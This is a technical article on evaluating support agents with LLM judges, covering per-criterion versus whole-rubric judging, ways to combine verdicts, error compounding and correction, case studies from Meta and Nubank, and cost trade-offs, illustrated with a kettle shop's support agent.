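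$L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how much the judge's analyses differ from the teacher's, and $L_{\text{preserve}}$ keeps the verdict lines and layout intact. Without $L_{\text{preserve}}$, the judge soon lost the ability to write in the required format. Training also shuffles the criteria, sometimes adds irrelevant ones, and uses no human labels.

The next table shows the share of verdicts that matched between separate and whole-rubric judging, before and after training.

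| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 60.9% → 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.4% → 91.4% | 72.0% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 76.8% → 90.0% | 72.2% → 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 70.1% → 83.6% |

SARA did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where the share of conversations with a full match also stayed at 36%. The researchers suggest that this judge had little room to improve and that yes/no verdicts give a coarser training signal than scores do. This only partly explains the result, since Qwen3-14B started just 1.3 points lower and did improve. With so few test conversations, the difference between the two models may be due to chance. Qwen3-32B improved by about one point in the reordering and noise tests.

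The training carried over to other material. Qwen3-14B, trained only on ResearchQA, rose from 72.2% to 82.0% on FLASK, more than it gained from training on FLASK itself. Some evidence suggests that SARA works by reducing the model's attention to its analysis of other criteria. In ten samples, the untrained Qwen3-14B directed 16.8% of its attention to its analysis of the first criterion while it wrote about the second, compared with 4.8% after training.

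Training a judge to reproduce its separate analyses, joined into one long answer, was simpler and about as effective. On ResearchQA, this raised Qwen3-14B's match rate to 90.9%, compared with 90.0% for SARA, but it changed the judge's original verdicts more. Both methods require a model that the developer can retrain, which rules out most commercial judges.

### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

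All of these match rates compare a judge with itself. A perfectly accurate judge would pass all four tests, but so would a judge that answered "met" to every criterion. The researchers acknowledge that separate verdicts can be wrong and that related criteria may give a judge useful context. For example, a judge might accept reply A's explanation of the refund as clear, then mark it down after checking the policy for another criterion. The other criterion would have interfered with the verdict on clarity, but it might also have improved it.

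As a check on quality, the researchers compared the HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Separate calls | Whole rubric | Whole rubric after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |

The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged the whole rubric at once. SARA removed nearly all of that advantage for Qwen3-8B, presumably because it trained the judge towards separate verdicts, which were worse to begin with.

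A changed verdict reveals little about accuracy, which here means agreement with GPT-4.1, another language model. Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed on 11.3% of criteria between separate calls and whole-rubric judging, but separate calls were only 1.5 points more accurate overall. When two yes/no verdicts differ, exactly one matches GPT-4.1's. So if both figures cover the same verdicts, separate calls matched GPT-4.1 on about 6.4 of those 11.3 points and whole-rubric judging on the other 4.9.

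Human labels are a better test, and Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions with both judging modes on nine human-labelled datasets. The kettle shop could run its own comparison by judging 100 conversations on six criteria in both modes. At an 11.3% rate of change, about 68 of the 600 verdicts would differ, and staff would only have to label those to find out which mode was more accurate.

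Other work also separates consistency from correctness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The judge should have reversed its verdicts, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for Llama's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, despite a manual check, but the judge often seems to have kept its verdict regardless of the criterion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubric made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

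### Halo in essay scores

The most careful measurement of halo is in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay scoring. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges scored each of 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, rating five writing skills in a single call each time.

To separate halo from real correlation, Sunkavalli first estimated the score that each essay should get. In the statistical model, the odds of a score $k$ instead of the next lower score depend on the essay's quality $\theta$, the judge's severity $\alpha$, the difficulty of the skill $\delta$, a small effect of the repetition $\rho$, and the difficulty $\tau_k$ of reaching that score:

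$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

The difference between the actual and expected score is the residual. If a judge scores an essay higher than expected on grammar, argument and structure, its residuals rise together. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between the residuals for different skills. It averaged 0.26 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations were higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of that to real differences in writing ability.

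The judges showed more halo than people in the planned comparison, but less when both had scored the same essays. Their halo of 0.26 was just past the threshold for counting as higher than the planned baseline of 0.148, which came from trained human raters who had scored English essays on different skills. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays too and analysed their scores together with the human ones. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' was 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

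When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters alone, halo in the same human scores was between 0.00 and 0.26. Adding the LLM judges probably changed the estimates because the statistical model estimates each essay's quality from all the raters in the analysis. When the judges outnumber the people, a person who simply disagrees with them about an essay's overall quality appears to have a halo. Sunkavalli considers the comparison between judges and humans unresolved, and halo figures from studies with different calibrations can't be compared.

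Sunkavalli also tested separate calls on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six cheaper judges. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was not part of the original plan, and it measured halo, not accuracy. The prompts asked for scores with no reasoning, so in the single call each score directly followed the last. A judge that explains each verdict before giving it may have more or less halo for separate calls to remove.

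## Combining module verdicts and measuring the combined result

Once the kettle shop has a verdict on each criterion, it needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one result. The argument for splitting the judge into modules rests on this step preserving any accuracy gained by asking narrower questions. Whether it does depends on which failures the rule lets good verdicts offset, and on how the modules' mistakes add up.

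### Which failures a good verdict can offset

The usual rule is a weighted average. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, the weights sum to 1, and the score is $\sum_i w_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the shop gives equal weight to courtesy, clarity, an apology, a clear next step and keeping to the returns policy. Reply A fails only the returns policy criterion and scores 0.8. Reply B offers the right remedy but fails only the apology criterion, so it also scores 0.8. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) describes a worse case, in which an answer that gives the wrong capital of France outscores the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

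Giving essential criteria more weight works for only a few of them. If the pass mark is 0.8, a single failed criterion makes the reply fail only if it carries more than 0.2 of the total weight, and at most four criteria can carry that much.

Better weights have brought modest gains. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare every pair of criteria by importance and derived the weights from its choices. On six benchmarks, with the same criteria and verdicts, these weights picked the preferred reply 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The team tuned two settings separately for each benchmark, which may overstate the gain. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gain from reweighting. With one judge the original weights did best, and with another the new ones added only 0.27 points. But the original weights already reflected importance on a scale from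 1 to 5, so reweighting had less to improve.

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead weight each verdict by its certainty. They ask the judge the same question in six wordings and give less weight to a verdict that changes with the wording. This can stop one uncertain verdict on tone from deciding between two otherwise equal replies. But the verdict on a reply's format may be certain while the verdict on whether its promise fits the policy is not. The shop would want a person to check that promise rather than have the uncertain verdict count for less.

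Some rules limit what good verdicts can offset. The framework by Rao and Callison-Burch allows negative weights, which subtract a penalty when the judge finds a particular fault. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, adds caps and gates to a weighted average:

$$
r = \begin{cases}
0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\
\min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if no gate fails but a must-pass criterion does} \\
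\sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here, $c_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is a cap below 1. The table shows the results of applying several rules to reply A, which meets every criterion except the returns policy.

| Rule | What reply A's good verdicts can offset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal weights | Any failure | 0.8 |
| Four equal weights of 1, and a penalty of 3 for a false promise | Part of the penalty | 0.25 |
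| Five equal weights, with a cap of 0.5 for a false promise | The failure, but only up to the cap | 0.5 |
| Gate on false promises | Nothing | 0 |
| Any failure flags the conversation | Nothing | Flagged |

The gate looks best for reply A, but it depends on the accuracy of the module that triggers it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a typical gate checks that the agent left the repository's tests alone, and LLM judges control only 0.85% of the total weight because of concerns about their bias and reliability. Detecting a support agent's worst failures, such as false promises, often requires a language model. If an LLM module wrongly flags 3% of sound replies, the gate gives those replies a zero.

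The rule also has to cover criteria that a module can't assess. If a reply meets four of six equally weighted criteria and fails one, and the judge can't assess the sixth, the score is 0.8 if the sixth is excluded and 0.67 if it counts as unmet. Rao and Callison-Burch support both options, so two developers can get different scores from identical verdicts.

### Learning the rule from people's ratings

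*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network to combine the verdicts. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each IT-help dialogue in separate calls. Eight were narrow, such as whether the replies were concise, and one was about overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4. The network used the probability GPT-3.5 gave each possible answer to predict the overall rating a particular human rater would give. Some of its parameters were shared across all 24 raters, and others were specific to one rater.

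Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of synthetic dialogues. They tested it on held-out synthetic dialogues and on 223 conversations between the raters and the systems. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting the overall rating.

| Basis of the prediction | Synthetic dialogues | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer on overall satisfaction | 0.856 | 0.901 |
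| The same answer, corrected for each rater | 0.801 | 0.784 |
| All nine answers, combined by the network | 0.396 | 0.422 |

Always predicting the average rating gives an error of 0.82, so the judge's own overall answer was less accurate than that constant prediction. Correcting the answer, much as *MELISSA* corrects its scores, reduced the error only slightly. Most of the gain came from the narrow questions. Removing the rater-specific parameters raised the error on real conversations to 0.601, still well below the error without the narrow questions.

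The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. On the synthetic dialogues, the network's predictions correlated at only 0.40 with the ratings. With ratings this spread out, a correlation of 0.40 implies an error of at least 0.75, so this correlation and the reported error can't both describe the same pool of ratings.

A learned rule can also make use of weak modules. The judge's answers about redundancy, conciseness and efficiency barely correlated with people's, but the network predicted people's answers to those questions much better by drawing on all nine of the judge's answers, which no fixed rule does.

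However, the network learns to give high scores despite failures that its raters overlooked. A customer who gets reply A doesn't know that the promise is false and may well be delighted. If the shop trained a network on customers' ratings, the network could learn to give little weight to false promises, the failure that matters most. The shop would need ratings from staff who know the policy.

### How small errors add up

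Suppose the shop has ten modules and flags a conversation if any of them reports a failure. Suppose also that each module wrongly flags 3% of the conversations that are sound on its criterion, and that these mistakes are independent. A sound conversation then passes all ten modules with probability $0.97^{10} = 0.737$, so the pipeline flags about 26% of sound conversations.

Now let 10% of conversations contain one defect, which the responsible module catches 90% of the time. When it misses, one of the other nine may still flag the conversation by mistake, so the pipeline's true-positive rate is

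$$1 - 0.1 \times 0.97^{9} = 0.924.$$

The share of all conversations that the pipeline flags is

$$0.1 \times 0.924 + 0.9 \times 0.263 = 0.329.$$

The shop measures a defect rate of 33% when the true rate is 10%, and 72% of the conversations it pulls for review are sound. Each module has a net detection rate of 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87, but the pipeline's net rate is 0.924 − 0.263 = 0.66. For the pipeline to wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound conversations, each module could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of them.

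The 26% figure assumes that the modules make errors independently. If all ten wrongly flagged the same conversations, the pipeline would wrongly flag only 3% of sound ones. Real pipelines probably fall in between.

Requiring two failures before flagging a conversation cuts false alarms to 3.5%, but the pipeline catches only 22% of defective conversations, since each has just one defect. An equally weighted average has the same weakness, because one failed module out of ten still leaves a score of 0.9.

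A team that only wants to know whether this month's agent is better than last month's can avoid the problem by averaging the ten modules' failure rates. The average will be too high, at 3.9% instead of 1%, but it will reflect 87% of any real change, compared with 66% for the any-failure rule. Combining verdicts therefore preserves accuracy reasonably well for tracking averages, but not for a single pass or fail verdict over many modules, unless their false-positive rates are very low.

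### From the flagged rate to the true rate

If the shop knows its pipeline's error rates, it can correct the inflated figure. Let $p$ be the true share of defective conversations and $y$ the share that the pipeline flags. With TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates,

$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \cdot p.$$

The expression in the last brackets is the net detection rate, or NDR. As Collot and colleagues point out, it is the slope of the line that relates the true rate to the measured one. If the defect rate falls by 2 points, the flagged rate falls by only 0.66 × 2 = 1.3 points. Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

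$$\hat{p} = \frac{y - \text{FPR}}{\text{NDR}} = \frac{0.329 - 0.263}{0.661} = 0.10$$

In practice, the shop has to estimate both error rates from conversations that its staff have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. If the pipeline judges $n$ conversations, and the staff have labelled $m_0$ sound and $m_1$ defective ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

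$$
\frac{1}{\text{NDR}^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + (1-\hat{p})^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat{p}^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right].
$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its centre. To make the interval more reliable when there are few labels, the method first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data behind each error rate. It then makes a similar adjustment to the flagged rate, shifts the centre slightly, and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1.

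With 10,000 judged conversations and labels for 100 sound and 100 defective ones, the shop's interval is wide, running from 0% to 21%. Judging more conversations would hardly help, because 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of conversation needs more labels, and in this case the sound ones clearly do. With 900 sound and 100 defective conversations labelled, the interval narrows to about 6% to 14%.

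But the staff would expect to find 900 sound and 100 defective conversations in a random sample of 1,000. Counting the defects in that sample would give them an interval of about 8% to 12% for the defect rate without using the pipeline. The correction makes sense for this pipeline only if the shop can reuse the labels over many weeks of traffic.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human-only labelling on the same budget. If the judge's two error rates are equal and it grades an unlimited number of conversations, it needs a net detection rate of at least 0.71 when half the conversations are defective. The same formula gives a minimum of 0.86 when 10% are defective. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena did well enough to beat human-only labelling, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

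In the paper's Chatbot Arena test of the method with GPT-4.1-mini, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. That example is unusually favourable because the judge's positive rate equals its false-positive rate, so the corrected rate is 0 and the method cuts off the lower half of the interval.

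### When the agent changes

The correction still works if the defect rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But a new version of the agent can easily change the judge's error rates too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges graded answers to exam questions from two small language models. In mathematics, one judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a net detection rate of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's. In biology, the rates were 0.18 and 0.53. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

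The same thing could happen to the kettle shop. Suppose a new agent makes defects in only 8% of conversations, but its longer replies raise the pipeline's false-positive rate from 26% to 32%. The pipeline now flags 37% of conversations. If the shop corrects that figure with the old error rates, it gets a defect rate of 16% and concludes that the new agent is worse than the old one. A low net detection rate magnifies such mistakes because the correction divides by it.

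Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the net detection rate separately for each agent before comparing them. Another option is PPI++, which starts from the average human label on the agent's own conversations. It then adds the difference between the judge's rate on all conversations and its rate on the labelled ones, multiplied by a factor that depends on how useful the judge is. When that factor is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, so a poor judge does little harm. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even with weak judges. However, PPI++ needs new human labels for every agent.

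### Meta's pipeline for business agents

Meta's pipeline illustrates these problems in a real product. Luo and Gao describe agents that answer customers on behalf of many businesses, each with its own catalogue, prices and procedures. When an agent fails, Meta needs to know whether the model made a mistake, which Meta can fix, or the business never supplied the information, which only the business can fix.

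If the kettle shop used such an agent, reply A would be a model failure because the returns policy was available. If a customer asked whether the replacement kettle came with a new warranty, and none of the shop's documents covered that, the failure would come from a gap in the business data.

Separate judges assess the dimensions in parallel, and each returns yes or no with its reasoning. They all get their facts from one versioned store, so two judges can't disagree just because they looked up different versions of the returns policy. An aggregation graph then combines the verdicts. It starts with gates that check whether the customer's request was clear, whether the agent understood it, and whether the agent handled an invalid conversation correctly. For valid conversations, one group of judges looks for model failures such as invented facts and wrong actions, another looks for missing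 or conflicting business data, and a third checks how the conversation ended.

The graph assigns each conversation to one of seven outcomes:

- fully resolved;
- partly resolved;
- invalid, but handled well;
- unfinished, but handled well;
- model failure only;
- gap in business data only;
- both kinds of failure.

Meta versions the graph separately from the judges, so it can change the definition of an outcome without editing a judge's prompt. Any change to the graph can change the reported rates even when the conversations stay the same, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the graph produced it.

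The pipeline reports a model failure if any one of many judges finds a failure, so false alarms accumulate. The "only" outcomes are also harder to get right because they require one kind of failure and the absence of the other. With the error rates from the worked example, a pipeline that caught 90% of data gaps but wrongly reported a model failure in 26% of data-gap-only conversations would put only 66% of those conversations in the right category. It would put another 24% under "both kinds of failure".

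### What Meta's audits found

Luo and Gao compared the pipeline's results on live traffic with independently reviewed human labels. The table shows the pipeline's net detection rates in successive audits.

| Audit | Model failures | Gaps in business data |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparator, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

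The pipeline had been in production for more than a year before its first audit. It flagged conversations with a model failure slightly less often than conversations without one, so its figure for model failures was worthless. Yet every component-level metric had looked acceptable. Luo and Gao explain that human reviewers had been correcting for mistakes in the judges' output.

They don't publish the component figures, but compounding errors could produce such a result. For example, ten independent modules that each catch 70% of their defects and wrongly flag 20% of sound conversations are each right about 80% of the time. Combined under an any-failure rule, they flag 96% of conversations with one defect and 89% of sound ones, a net detection rate of 0.07. Another possible cause is that the component tests used easier or older conversations than live traffic.

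The later improvement from 0.22 to 0.550 matters because a real 10-point drop in model failures would appear as 5.5 points instead of 2.2. The cause is unclear because Meta changed the judges, the guidelines, the reviewers' training and the audit samples over the same period.

The pipeline beat the human comparator on gaps in business data. This is plausible because checking a reply against a long catalogue is tedious for people, but Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals. They also call the comparator "human co-pilot", their name for people and judges working together, so it may not represent people alone. In a separate series of readings for one agent in one location, people were ahead by 0.29 on the same dimension.

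That series covers 138 days. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.55 on model failures and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three other dimensions, while the human reviewers' rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Progress stopped over the next ten weeks, when most readings moved by no more than 0.05 and the judge lost 0.07 on business-data gaps, about two fifths of what it had gained there. Eventually the reviewers' labels always matched the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat the human rate from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect, since no one can detect a reviewer's mistakes from labels that always match the reference.

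### People, judges and both together

In Meta's combined workflow, a judge and a person label the conversation independently. If they agree, their label stands. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. The table shows how well each arrangement recognised completed tasks for two agents. The net detection rates in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

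| Agent | Who labels | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge only | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| | Person only | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| | Both | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| B | Judge only | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| | Person only | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| | Both | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of conversations labelled as completed that were completed, and recall is the share of completed tasks that were labelled as completed. The combined workflow did best on every measure for both agents, but the samples may be very small. All of agent A's percentages fit a sample of 78 conversations, 26 of them completed. In a sample of that size, the combined workflow would have recognised only one more completed task than the person did alone, but it would have produced 8 false positives instead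 of 18.

The stronger reviewer also helped. Two people who labelled independently and sent their disagreements to the same reviewer might have done just as well, but Luo and Gao don't report this comparison.

All these figures depend on human reference labels, which can be wrong. Experts at Meta revised some of their labels after reviewing disagreements. On one product, human review was finding only 24% of gaps in business data until an investigation raised that to 81%.

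Errors like these can make a good judge look bad. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are defective, and that the reference labels correctly mark 90 of those as defective but also wrongly mark 18 others. A perfect judge would flag only the 100 defective conversations, but measured against these labels, its true-positive rate would be 90 out of 108 and its false-positive rate 10 out of 892. Its net detection rate would be 0.82 instead of 1. If the reviewers had seen the judge's verdict first, they might adopt its mistakes, and the labels could then make the judge look better than it is. That is a good reason to keep the first human review blind, as Meta does.

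Reviewers' labels need checking even when the reviewers agree. Luo and Gao note that agreement can fall while the labels improve, for example when reviewers who used to pass nearly everything begin to notice defects.

### Nubank's evaluators and customer ratings

Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, uses a simpler arrangement for its support agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five yes/no evaluators for an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Three analysts labelled each example, and the majority vote set the final label. A program then rewrote the evaluators' prompts, using the analysts' written reasons and a stronger model's critique of the evaluators' mistakes. The table shows accuracy on held-out examples for the four evaluators with published results.

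| Evaluator | Always the commoner label | First prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Check of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Gupta and colleagues report accuracy and kappa but not net detection rates. The test set for the evaluator that checks verification had about 27 examples, 6 of them with the rarer label, and the rewritten prompt got 3 wrong. The net detection rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.86, depending on which 3 they were.

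Meta combines its verdicts through a graph of rules, while Nubank tracks the average failure rate across its evaluators. The average avoids the compounding of an any-failure rule, but doesn't give a single verdict on each conversation. Gupta and colleagues also found that, across the deployed versions of the card agent, lower failure rates went with higher net promoter scores, which measure how likely customers are to recommend the service. The two best versions reduced the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised the promoter score by 37.

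This is useful evidence that the evaluators measure something customers care about, which Meta's audits don't test. But each version built on earlier ones and often added new tools, so failure rates and ratings may have improved together for reasons the evaluators didn't capture. Nubank also used the evaluators to reject weak versions before launch, so no customer ratings show whether those versions really were worse.

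The size of the change in failure rates is a poor guide to the change in promoter score across agents. For Nubank's debt agent, evaluator failures fell by 3.5 points and the promoter score rose by 40. For its credit-limit agent, failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but the promoter score rose by 4.5.

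## What splitting a judge costs

Language model providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word, and an output token costs several times as much as an input token. A judge that makes a separate call for each criterion processes the same conversation again each time. The added cost depends on the length of the conversation, the number of criteria and the provider's price for repeated text.

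### The cost of one conversation

Let $C$ be the number of tokens that every call needs, which covers the conversation and any policy or instructions. Let $n$ be the number of criteria, $t$ the tokens in each criterion, $o$ the output tokens per verdict, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token. A whole-rubric call costs

$$p_{\text{in}}(C + nt) + p_{\text{out}}\,no.$$

Per-criterion judging costs

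$$p_{\text{in}}\big(C + (n-1)\,dC + nt\big) + p_{\text{out}}\,no,$$

where $d$ is the fraction of the normal price that the provider charges for text it has just processed. Without a discount, $d$ is 1. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of a prompt's opening and charges less for later prompts that begin the same way.

Suppose the kettle shop's judge evaluates a 4,000-token conversation against ten criteria of 100 tokens each and writes 150 tokens per verdict. The model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

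| Arrangement | Input (cents) | Output (cents) | Total (cents) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-rubric | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Per-criterion, no caching | 4.10 | 0.75 | 4.85 | 3.9 |
| Per-criterion, repeated text at a tenth of the price | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 1.3 |

The output costs the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from rereading the conversation. As conversations get longer, the ratio approaches 10 without caching and 1.9 with it.

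The shop gets the discount only if the conversation comes before the criterion in the prompt, because a cache matches prompts from the beginning. The shop may also have to wait for the first call before sending the other nine, since calls that arrive together can all miss the cache.

### Measured costs and accuracy

Rao and Callison-Burch ran three inexpensive LLM judges in both modes on the same 1,021 texts. The texts averaged 4.9 criteria each, so per-criterion judging took 5,003 requests. The last two columns of the table show how much more accurate whole-rubric judging was, in percentage points.

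| Judge | Per-criterion (dollars) | Whole-rubric (dollars) | Cost ratio | Whole-rubric accuracy gain, nine datasets | Gain without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.84 | 1.01 | 1.82 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.59 | 11.52 | 1.79 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.18 | 3.40 | 1.23 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

Judging each criterion separately took nearly five times as many requests as judging the whole rubric at once, but cost less than twice as much. This is mainly because a judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion in either mode, and output made up 68% of Luna's whole-rubric cost. Caching also narrowed the gap for Luna, whose per-criterion judging would otherwise have cost 2.36 times as much as whole-rubric judging.

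The cache saved money only on the instructions. Each of Luna's requests began with about 1,900 tokens that many other requests shared, followed by the criterion and then the text under review. Because the criterion came before the text, the text was almost always billed at full price. This added little to the cost, since the criterion and text together averaged only about 490 tokens.

A support conversation can be much longer. With 3,500 more tokens in every text, the two totals would have been about $6.22 and $1.91, a ratio of 3.3, at Luna's uncached input rate of $0.25 per million tokens. Putting the text before the criterion could avoid most of that increase, but the developer would have to check that the new order doesn't change the verdicts.

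The judges also produced more output in separate calls. Luna averaged 173 output tokens per verdict in separate calls and 114 in whole-rubric calls, mostly because its reasoning was longer in separate calls. The kettle example assumes equal output, so it may understate the cost of splitting for a judge that reasons before it answers.

The extra spending did not consistently improve accuracy. Of 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each dataset, only four showed a significant difference before correction for multiple testing. Whole-rubric judging did better on learner essays, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It did worse on answers to everyday questions for Luna, by 5.3 points, and on assistant replies for Gemini, by 4.5 points. Only the two essay differences remained significant after correction, and Luna still gave the right score to only about a fifth of the pairs on the essays.

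The dataset most relevant to developers of conversational agents contains ratings of whole dialogues on ten criteria. Whole-rubric judging did not change Luna's accuracy there, lowered Gemini's by 2.6 points and raised DeepSeek's by 3.0. With only 25 dialogues, the confidence intervals are 9 to 12 points wide, so a useful difference in either direction is possible.

Across all nine datasets, Luna's verdicts differed between whole-rubric requests and separate calls on 24.3% of criteria. But when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of the whole-rubric requests unchanged, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed. Much of the apparent criterion interference in this judge is therefore random variation, which repeating requests could reduce more directly than separate calls.

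### What gates save

A gate saves money by stopping some conversations before the later modules run. If module $i$ costs $c_i$ and gate $j$ lets through a share $s_j$ of the conversations that reach it, the expected cost is

$$c_1 + s_1c_2 + s_1s_2c_3 + \dots$$

Suppose the kettle shop turns the first of its ten modules into a gate. Without caching, each module costs 0.485 cents. If the gate stops 5% of conversations, the average cost falls from 4.85 to 4.63 cents. If it stops 60%, the cost falls to 2.23 cents, which is still more than the 1.25 cents that a whole-rubric call costs. The gate would have to stop about 82% of conversations to match that price, or 32% with caching.

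A gate that stops only bad conversations therefore saves very little when the agent is good. A router that skips the refund modules for questions about opening hours might save much more.

Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026), in *Grading the Unannotated*, show how large the savings can be when most cases are easy to reject. Their task was to grade how well a skill matches a sentence from a job advertisement. The judge answered up to four yes/no questions in order, each in its own call, and the first "no" fixed the grade:

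1. Is the skill from the same occupational domain?
2. Does the sentence mention or imply the activity?
3. Is the skill at the right level of detail?
4. Is it equivalent to a skill that a person had already assigned to the sentence?

Fewer than 1% of roughly 3.7 million test pairs got past the second question, so nearly all needed at most two calls. This let Veys and colleagues add a second judge from another model family for the last two questions with only about 1% more calls. The second judge lowered the grade of 6,449 of the 31,557 pairs it checked.

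They also compared the gates with a single call that returned the grade directly. On 280 pairs, the gates had a weighted kappa of 0.69 with a human expert, while two versions of the single call had 0.62 and 0.63. The average error was 0.53 grades with the gates and about 0.66 with the single call. This is some of the better evidence that splitting can improve accuracy, but a single call that answered the questions separately might have done as well. The released grades also include the second judge's corrections, which may account for part of the difference.

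A gate also adds its own cost, which offsets part of what it saves. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), a small model screened requests so that an LLM reviewer could skip the clearly harmless ones. This reduced the cost by only 4.3% once the small model's tokens were counted. The gain in speed was larger, because the small model released 34% to 41% of requests in about 0.3 seconds, while the reviewer took several seconds.

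### What gates lose

If a module catches 90% of the defective conversations it receives, but a gate before it wrongly filters out 5% of all defective conversations, their combined true-positive rate is 85.5%. With three such gates in a row, the rate falls to 77%. Testing the module alone would not reveal this loss.

*From Structure to Validity* measured the effect by editing good responses to break known criteria and having the judge identify exactly which ones were broken. In one arrangement, the judge checked every criterion. In another, it first looked at broad categories, then checked only the criteria in the categories that seemed to contain a problem.

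DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost equally accurate with and without routing when a response broke one criterion. When violations were spread over several categories, routing reduced its accuracy from 23.9% to 16.4%, and that of Llama 3.1 405B from 40.6% to 38.5%. A single routing mistake about a category caused the judge to miss every violation in it.

Showing the judge the category above each criterion, while still having it check every criterion, improved accuracy in all six tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. The kettle shop could do the same for serious failures such as false promises, and use gates only for criteria where a miss does less harm. It could also run every module on a small random sample of the conversations its gates stop, to measure what they miss.

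### Waiting time and maintenance

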